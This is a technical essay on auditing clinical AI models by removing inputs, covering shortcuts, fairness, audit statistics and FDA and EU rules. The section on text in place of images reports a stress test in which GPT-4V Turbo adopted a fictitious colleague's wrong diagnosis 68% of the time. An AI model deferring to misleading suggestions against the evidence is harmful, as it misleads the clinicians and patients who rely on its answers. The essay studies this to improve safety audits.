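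The time of an order can also be informative. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, studied how healthcare processes affect the predictive value of 272 common laboratory tests at two large Boston hospitals. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains one mechanism. Hospitals collect routine blood samples early in the morning so that the results are ready when the team visits patients, so a sample taken at another hour is more likely to come from a patient who worries the staff. The hour of the order predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. For example, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues write that patients with abnormal white blood cell counts survive longer, on average, than patients whose counts were normal but measured at unusual times.

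They also tested how well a model could predict outcomes from clinicians' actions alone. They used 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals and gave the model demographics, basic admission details and the items the hospital charged for on the first day. The charges listed tests and drugs but no results. The table compares the model's AUROCs with those of a published benchmark that used full records.

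| Outcome | First-day charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The charges model did well considering that some patients arrived shortly before midnight and had less than an hour of data. The comparison with the benchmark is rough, though, because the benchmark came from only two hospitals and the charges study left out admissions that ended on the first day.

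Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", predicting what the doctor already suspects. This is plausible, but their experiment shows only that clinicians' actions are enough for a fairly good prediction. A model with the full record could reach the same score from blood pressure and laboratory values, since sick patients have both abnormal results and more tests.

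*Bi-Axial Transformers* (DeVries, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) tested the pattern of missing data separately from the measured values, using models trained on 11,988 intensive care stays, about 14% of which ended in death. One version of each model received only a grid of ones and zeros showing which of 37 measurements existed at each time. These versions still predicted death better than chance. Versions given only the values performed close to the full models, so the two inputs seem largely redundant.

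Staff can test sick patients much more often than healthy ones. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia, using a standard scale of health before surgery. Patients in class 4, who have life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients in class 1, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. This helps explain why the count-only model of Ismukhamedova and colleagues predicted death so well.

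Filling in missing laboratory values does not necessarily hide which tests staff ordered. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used a separate model to estimate the missing values and found that the prediction model still had partial access to this information.

Missing values can also look like measurements. In the ICU discharge study, the average oxygen saturation was 73% and the average body temperature was 69°F, although the medians were both about 95. Averages this low are impossible in living patients, so the data almost certainly contain zeros where nobody recorded a value. Zeros in about 23% of the oxygen readings would explain that average. Newborns made up 20% of the stays and may account for most of the missing values. Only 3.6% of them returned to intensive care, compared with 10% of all patients. The model may therefore have used the "vital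 signs" input partly to identify newborns, and some of the effect of removing that input may have had nothing to do with heart rate or blood pressure.

### Demographics

Deleting the demographics token removes a patient's recorded ethnicity, but a model can still perform differently across ethnic groups. In *The Multimodal Paradox*, Sampath, Pratheesh and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether emergency patients would need intensive care within 24 hours. With vital signs as the only input, the model identified 69.4% of the White patients who needed it and 56.5% of the non-White patients who did. Race was not an input, so this gap cannot come from the model using recorded race directly. The paper gives no confidence intervals or group sizes, so chance may explain part of the gap.

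The researchers then added the other modalities one at a time. This improved the models' overall performance, but the effect on fairness varied. In the intensive care task, the model flagged a larger share of patients and found a larger share of true cases in both groups. The researchers treat this as an improvement in fairness, although fairness depends on whether the gap between the groups narrows. In a second task, predicting which emergency patients the hospital would admit, the gap between White and non-White patients in the share flagged widened as they added modalities.

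They also hid modalities at random when testing the finished models, and both performance and fairness declined. A removal audit that reports only the average change could miss the decline in fairness. For example, deleting the laboratory results might lower accuracy by two points overall, but by one point for one group and six for a smaller one.

A model can also have similar detection rates across groups without predicting well. In the second task, a model that used only chest X-rays identified 99.9% of the White patients who were admitted and 100% of the non-White patients who were admitted, because it predicted admission for nearly everyone. Its AUROC was 0.513, barely better than chance.

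In the ICU discharge study, removing age alone from the model changed predicted risk by an average of 0.0134, compared with 0.0119 for insurance, 0.0094 for ethnicity and 0.0044 for gender. Insurance had nearly as much effect as age, which is hard to justify on medical grounds. The feature with the largest effect, at 0.0926, was the number of times the patient had moved between wards before intensive care. Overlap between the demographic features may hide some of the model's reliance on them.

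### Text in place of images

When a model receives both an image and a description of the patient, the text may be enough to answer the question. In *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023) tested several models on 945 image quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with five possible answers. GPT-4V Turbo, the strongest model in the study, was right 63% of the time with the image and the text, 48% with only the text and 37% with only the image. People who took the quizzes online averaged 49%.

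Results varied widely between quizzes, which the averages do not show. When the text was little more than "What is the diagnosis?", the model did no better with both inputs than with the image alone. When the text was long, adding the image did not improve the model's performance. An auditor could therefore conclude that the same model relies on images or that it does not, depending on the quizzes chosen. Longer text did not help the human participants.

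Relying on text is sensible when the text is right, and radiologists do it too. Buckley and colleagues tested what happens when the text is wrong. They took the 348 quizzes that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the image alone and added an imaginary colleague's suggestion of a different answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 27%, and the model chose the suggested answer 68% of the time. With an invented patient history that pointed to the wrong disease, accuracy fell to 6.8%.

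Some of this fall comes from selecting only answers that were correct the first time. The model's answers varied between runs, and some of the 348 correct answers must have been lucky guesses, so accuracy would have dropped below 100% even without the suggestion. But random variation would not have led the model to the colleague's answer so often.

GPT-4V Turbo is now several generations old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models. But the problem still occurred in the 2026 chest radiograph audit described earlier, where one system received the images but did not use them at all.

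### Cues in written cases

Text contains many separate pieces of evidence, and a model may use some well and others badly. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, examined this in five open language models. Their main dataset had 500 structured cases. They divided the evidence in each case into eight units, such as a symptom or a risk factor, and asked the model to choose a diagnosis from a list for every combination of units. They measured the model's preference with a margin:

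margin = log-probability of the diagnosis − log-probability of its closest competitor

In some cases of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, the family history mentioned the disease by name. Removing this history from one case lowered the margin by 9.50 in Qwen2.5-7B, but the model still ranked myasthenia gravis first. In BioMistral-7B, removal lowered the margin by only 6.13, but the top diagnosis changed. Because the margin is a difference between logarithms, Qwen's preference for the disease over its closest competitor fell by a factor of about 13,000 and BioMistral's by about 460. An auditor who counted only changed answers would have missed the larger effect.

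It is debatable whether this is a shortcut, because family history is legitimate evidence that would also make a doctor more confident. Liao and colleagues call it "shortcut-like" because the exact name of the disease can dominate the decision. They could test this further by rewriting the history to describe the relative's illness without naming it. If the margin stayed high, the model would be using the medical content rather than matching words.

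The same input can be good evidence for one disease and irrelevant to another. Removing information about the skin lowered the margin for lupus by 7.50, which is reasonable because lupus often causes rashes. Removing the same information raised the margin for inguinal hernia, a bulge in the groin, by 2.25 without changing the diagnosis's rank. The skin information had probably been supporting competing diagnoses.

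Five medical reviewers judged 130 of the strongest interactions, which are effects that pieces of evidence have together beyond their separate effects. They found 111 to be valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 came from a group of 20 that the researchers had flagged as possible misuse of absent findings. For example, the absence of recent travel increased support for a diagnosis of an asthma attack. The researchers deliberately included many suspicious interactions, so 11 in 130 is not an estimate of how often models make such mistakes.

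Removing one piece of evidence at a time found none of the 11 unwanted dependencies, and testing pairs found four. Testing sets of up to three found all 11, but only because the reviewers' sample came from that test.

The method of removal affected the results here too. In a check on 200 cases, deleting evidence produced an average of 1.38 suspicious interactions per case in BioMistral, while replacing it with "not specified" produced 0.15. For Qwen, the averages were 2.38 and 2.17. The deletion itself may therefore have caused much of BioMistral's apparent misuse of evidence.

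### Telling a shortcut from sound medicine

To judge a dependency, an auditor can ask whether the input is available in time, whether the pattern holds at other hospitals, whether there is a clinical reason for it, and whether relying on it is fair.

Developers should first decide when the model has to make its prediction, because that determines which data are available. Ramadan and colleagues recommend including only data that the hospital's system had already stored by then, because an event's recorded time can be earlier than the time at which anyone could look it up. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that simply banning future information is not enough.

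The way researchers build a dataset can leak the outcome into a model's inputs. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes sepsis datasets in which the records of patients with sepsis stop when it begins, while other patients' records continue until discharge. The time since admission is always available, but in these datasets it partly reveals who develops sepsis. The definition of the outcome can also cause leaks. *Label leakage unmasked* examines autism screening models whose inputs include the questionnaire answers that determine the label, so the models only have to learn the scoring rule.

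**Stability** is best tested with data from another hospital, ideally one with different routines. Diagnosis codes are a likely weak point. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* notes that emergency patients may have codes only for the complaint that brought them in, while other inpatients also have codes for chronic diseases. An auditor can compare codes with laboratory results, as *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* does for seven conditions, including kidney injury and anaemia, in three patient groups from two institutions. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* suggests repeating the analysis with a different outcome definition if local practice helps define the outcome, such as a definition of sepsis that does not involve antibiotics. Stability is not sufficient, however, because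 hospitals can share the same bias.

There has to be a clinical reason to link this input to this outcome, as the skin example shows. Using the input should also suit the model's purpose. A model that infers risk from doctors' orders may be adequate for forecasting how many beds a hospital will need, but it is much less useful for advising those doctors, who already know what they ordered and why.

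Checking a model for fairness requires separate results for each group of patients. Suppose staff order fewer tests for patients who do not speak English. A model that treats few tests as a sign of good health would underestimate those patients' risk, even though the number of tests is available and the pattern may hold at many hospitals.

The table applies the criteria to five possible dependencies of a model that advises clinicians about the current admission. The judgements are rough, and local evidence could change most of them.

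| Dependency | Available in time? | Stable? | Clinical reason? | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final billing code for brain death | No | Does not matter | Circular | Does not matter |
| Blood test ordered at 3 a.m. | Yes | Depends on routines | Indirect, through a clinician's concern | Only if staff test all groups alike |
| High lactate | Once the result is back | Probably | Strong | Probably, but needs checking |
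| Type of insurance | Yes | Unlikely outside the United States | Weak, partly a substitute for age | Doubtful |
| Disease named in the family history | Yes | Depends on how staff write histories | Real, but easy to overweight | Depends on who has a recorded history |

The 3 a.m. blood test is the hardest to judge, because using the model could change what the order means. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who suspects a dangerous condition, orders a test and gets a normal result. The doctor may rule out the condition, while the model still predicts a high risk because the doctor ordered the test. If the doctor responds to that prediction by ordering more tests, those orders no longer reflect the same suspicion as the orders in the training data, and the model's later predictions become less reliable.

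## What input removal can support in a safety audit

The runs proposed for the eICU stay would test one suspected dependency in one patient. A hospital deciding whether to use a model also needs to know how often the dependency occurs, how much it changes predictions and whether it affects some groups of patients more than others. To answer those questions, the auditor needs a cohort and must set the rules before seeing any results.

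### How many patients the audit needs

Suppose an auditor picks n patients at random, tests one stay from each and finds no harmful shift. If the true frequency of harmful shifts is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If shifts were more common than this, the auditor would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one.

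| Patients tested, none with a harmful shift | 95% upper bound on the frequency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For large samples the bound is close to 3/n, which is easy to remember.

The contrastive model that Wang and colleagues tested showed no change in any of three stays. Even if they had picked those stays at random, harmful shifts could still occur in up to 63% of patients. Each deletion removed a different modality, so only one stay had its diagnoses removed, and the upper bound for that deletion is 95%.

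The formula does not apply to examples someone chose because they were interesting. If a shift occurs in 1% of stays, a researcher who looks through 300 stays has a 95% chance of finding at least one to publish. Its heat map would look the same as one from a model that shifts in every patient.

The auditor also has to count patients rather than predictions. The many predictions from one stay come from largely the same record, so they provide far less information than the same number of separate patients. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA (the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices) warns that ignoring repeated measurements can make confidence intervals too narrow, and suggests bootstrap resampling as one remedy. Lotfinia and colleagues used this method in their chest radiograph audit, drawing a random sample of whole patients 1,000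 times and recalculating each rate for every sample.

### What counts as unchanged

An audit needs an equivalence margin, the largest change that the auditor will treat as no change. Wang and colleagues do not report one.

A nonsignificant difference does not establish that removing an input leaves predictions nearly unchanged, because the study may have been too small to detect a change. Suppose removing the diagnoses from 20 patients' records raises predicted risk by 0.05 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.11. The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes changes that would matter a great deal in patient care. With a margin of 0.02, the auditor could claim equivalence only if the whole interval lay between −0.02 and 0.02. A study too small to estimate the change precisely would therefore fail to show equivalence.

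Individual changes can cancel out in an average, so it is safer to count the patients whose predicted probability changed by more than the margin. The auditor should also count those whose prediction crossed the threshold for a clinical decision, such as a review prompted by a predicted risk of death above 0.10.

Removing an input will move few patients across the threshold if few started near it. In a cohort where almost everyone has a predicted risk below 0.02, there could be hardly any crossings even if the model relies heavily on the removed input. The auditor should therefore report crossings separately for patients who started close to the threshold.

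Clinicians should choose the margin, since they know what size of change would alter care. They can check it against how much the prediction varies when staff measure the same patient twice. The FDA describes such studies, called precision studies, for devices that take physiological measurements. If a second blood sample typically changes the prediction by 0.03, a margin of 0.01 would limit the change from removing an input to less than the change from repeating the blood test.

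When a model makes repeated predictions during a stay, the auditor also has to choose which times to compare, such as 6, 24 and 48 hours after admission. Taking the largest change across all predictions would make long stays look less stable because they contain more predictions.

Results by patient group need their own sample sizes. In this made-up audit, the auditor requires the upper bound on threshold crossings to be below 2%:

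| Main language | Patients | Crossed the threshold | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 540 | 4 | 1.7% | Pass |
| Other | 60 | 0 | 4.9% | Too few patients |
| All patients | 600 | 4 | 1.5% | Pass |

One group does not pass, even though it is the only group with no crossings. The audit has not shown that these patients are safe, but the result is not evidence of harm either. It would need 149 patients from this group, with no crossings, to reach the same standard. An auditor who reported only the bottom row would miss this.

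### An audit protocol

In the time-series case, after the hourly measurements were removed, the non-contrastive model gave most of its attention to a token that included the patient's ethnicity. The model may therefore rely on ethnicity, and an audit could test this as follows.

1. **Name the dependency** in a form that could turn out to be false, such as "without the hourly measurements, this version's predictions of death depend on recorded ethnicity". This rules out treating any change in a heat map as confirmation.

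2. **Fix the method and margins.** The auditor writes down how to remove each input, which patients to include, when to compare predictions and what result counts as a pass. This rules out choosing the replacement value or the margin that gives the preferred answer. The FDA recommends the same discipline for validation studies, because analyses chosen after the fact can bias the result.

3. **Remove the target input alone** from every stay in the cohort. If predictions stay within the margin, the auditor can rule out that the model often needs the target. The model may still use it.

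4. **Remove each suspected substitute**, first alone and then together with the target. A small effect in both cases rules out that suspect as an important substitute on its own, though several inputs may still cover for one another. Testing many suspects also produces false alarms. With ten independent tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one is 40%, so the auditor should confirm any finding on patients held back for the purpose.

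5. **Compare attention with its default.** If the weights match what renormalisation alone would produce, the auditor can rule out that the heat map shows a change in the attention scores. This step cannot rule out a dependence, but any unexpected token with a large excess should go back through step 4 as a new suspect.

6. **Confirm by swap or patch.** Here the auditor would change the recorded ethnicity before the encoder combines it with age, insurance and the other demographic items, and leave those items alone. If predictions move, the cause cannot be a blank or meaningless input. If they stay within the margin, the auditor can rule out a large direct effect of the recorded value in these patients.

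7. **Repeat the audit at another hospital** with the same model and margins. A matching result rules out a quirk of one hospital's records. For clinical validation in general, the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate.

8. **Have clinicians judge legitimacy**, using the criteria for telling a shortcut from sound medicine. They need to know which input matters, when it becomes available, how far it moves predictions and for whom. Each should answer before hearing the others, as the FDA recommends for experts who label data. This step rules out treating every dependence as a fault, or every accurate prediction as acceptable.

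The strength of a clean result also depends on how well the tests detect real problems. The auditor can estimate this by planting shortcuts in a copy of the model. If the tests find 80% of the planted shortcuts and the audit finds nothing in 300 patients, the upper bound rises from 1.0% to about 1.2%. This correction assumes that real dependencies are as easy to find as planted ones, which is optimistic.

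A successful audit could support a statement such as "At these two hospitals, with the hourly measurements deleted, changing recorded ethnicity moved fewer than 2% of adult patients across the 10% threshold for predicted death." Another auditor could check this statement because it specifies the patients, the intervention and the margin. The audit could not support the broader claim that the model ignores ethnicity.

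### Changing the record and changing the patient

Removal tests show what the model would predict if the record were different (a model counterfactual). Clinicians often want to know what would happen to the patient if their care or condition were different (a patient counterfactual), and the two effects can be in opposite directions.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, some of whom receive a drug that raises blood pressure:

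| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill, given the drug | 180 | 72 | 40% |
| Severely ill, not given the drug | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Less ill, not given the drug | 800 | 40 | 5% |

A simple model's only input is whether the record lists the drug. It correctly predicts a 40% risk of death for patients who received the drug. Of the 820 patients who did not receive it, 52 died, so the model predicts a risk of about 6% for them. Deleting the drug from a treated patient's record therefore lowers the predicted risk from 40% to 6%. But if the two severely ill groups are otherwise alike, withholding the drug from that patient would have raised the real risk from 40% to 60%.

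The model is well calibrated and the removal test is accurate. The test shows that the model uses the drug as a sign of severe illness, which is what an auditor wants to know. It provides no evidence about whether the drug works. A model that also used vital signs and laboratory results could better separate severity from treatment, but a removal test would not show whether it had captured every reason doctors had for prescribing the drug. Estimating the drug's effect requires a randomised trial, or a causal analysis that accounts for who received the drug and why.

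The same caution applies to diagnoses. Deleting a diagnosis of kidney failure from a record shows how the model responds when the diagnosis isn't recorded. The patient still has kidney failure, and the laboratory results still reflect it.

### Proxies, closed products and updates

Changing a recorded attribute leaves its proxies in place. A model that never receives ethnicity can still draw on language, insurance, the hospital ward or patterns in who gets which tests. An auditor can partly check for proxies by training a separate model to predict the removed attribute from the remaining inputs. If it predicts well, the information is still available to the clinical model, which may or may not use it. If it does no better than chance, a proxy is less likely, but a more capable model might have found one. The auditor therefore also has to compare errors across patient groups, whatever the removal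 test shows.

Hospitals auditing commercial products often have no access to attention weights or internal activations, so they would have to skip the attention comparison and use swaps instead of patches. The FDA expects developers to give it enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent model, but recommends only a high-level description of the architecture for the product's labelling. The agency is therefore in a much better position than the hospital to ask for an internal test.

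Some products display only an alert, so the hospital can count threshold crossings but cannot measure smaller changes in probability. If the software reads directly from the hospital's record system, the auditor needs a separate test copy so that altered records never reach the staff treating patients.

The results apply only to the model version that the auditor tested. Retraining can change what a model relies on with almost no change in accuracy, as the study of continual learning described earlier found in models outside medicine. Manufacturers can also make some updates without submitting a new marketing application to the FDA for each one, if a "predetermined change control plan" covers them. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the final guidance on these plans from August 2025.

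A hospital should repeat the audit after every update that changes the model. Reusing the original cohort and margins reduces the work and allows a patient-by-patient comparison with the old version. The developer must not train or tune on that cohort, or the comparison will make the new model look better than it is. According to the FDA, a new version of a device needs a new unique device identifier, so recording the identifier with the results would show which version was audited.

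### What regulators and reporting standards require

Testing which inputs a clinical model relies on could help to satisfy provisions in the FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices and decision support and in the EU AI Act. It could also help to satisfy provisions in TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI, the main tools for reporting and appraising studies of clinical prediction models. As of December 2026, none of these specifically requires such a test.

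The FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices comes closest to this topic when it discusses confounding. Its example is melanoma photographs that include a ruler, where a model could learn to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer. The FDA warns that such a pattern is hard to find if the test data contain it too, and recommends representative test data, generally from sites that did not supply the training data. Testing on such data should expose a shortcut that fails at the new sites, but it would miss one that works at all of them.

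In the draft, the FDA also recommends that labelling explain the effect on performance if losing an input may stop a device from producing an output. That recommendation does not clearly cover the models in the intensive care study, because they still make predictions without the missing input. The agency also warns that poorly designed visual explanation tools "could also significantly mislead users" and recommends that developers validate such tools. Developers who want to show clinicians attention heat maps therefore have good reason to test whether the maps reflect the model's behaviour.

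These recommendations are not binding, and the document is still a draft. Finalising it is reportedly among the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The agency is at an earlier stage with devices based on generative AI. In August, it published a discussion paper asking for views on how to evaluate these devices before they reach the market and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

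Some decision support software is not legally a medical device in the United States. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, sets out the four criteria for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, must work with medical information, must support a professional's judgement without replacing it, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. A model that reads chest X-rays fails the first criterion. The FDA also says software remains a device if it predicts in-hospital death from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care.

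For exempt software, the FDA recommends that developers list the inputs, explain their relevance and describe in plain language how the algorithm works, even if it is proprietary. The output should also alert the clinician to missing or unexpected values. From this information, a clinician can learn which inputs the software receives, but these may differ from the inputs it uses. For example, a list containing lactate and insurance would be accurate whether the model relied almost entirely on lactate or almost entirely on insurance.

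Hospitals that build their own models can usually inspect every part of them, so they could carry out the full protocol. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Gottlieb thinks these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

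Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a medical device that uses AI is high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to approve it. Developers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and thresholds set in advance, examine their data for bias, and make the systems accurate and resilient to errors. They must also tell users how well the system performs, including for specific groups where appropriate. A removal audit could provide evidence that developers have met several of these duties, particularly on resilience when data are missing, but the Act leaves the choice of tests largely to developers and technical standards.

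Most of these duties do not apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The law firm CMS lists medical devices among those products. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Medical device law still applies in the meantime.

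The amendment could also give hospitals a legal basis for comparing removal results between ethnic groups, which requires knowing each patient's ethnicity. The original Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends that permission to organisations that use the systems, with the same safeguards.

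TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for researchers who develop or evaluate clinical prediction models. Researchers who follow it define each predictor and when it was measured, explain how they handled missing data, report performance in key groups and describe what users should do when an input is unavailable. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps reviewers judge a study's quality and risk of bias, including whether the predictors would be available when clinicians use the model. Reviewers who check this would catch the final billing codes described earlier. Neither tool sets a standard for evidence of hidden reliance, so a study could satisfy both and still support a claim about it with three selected heat maps.
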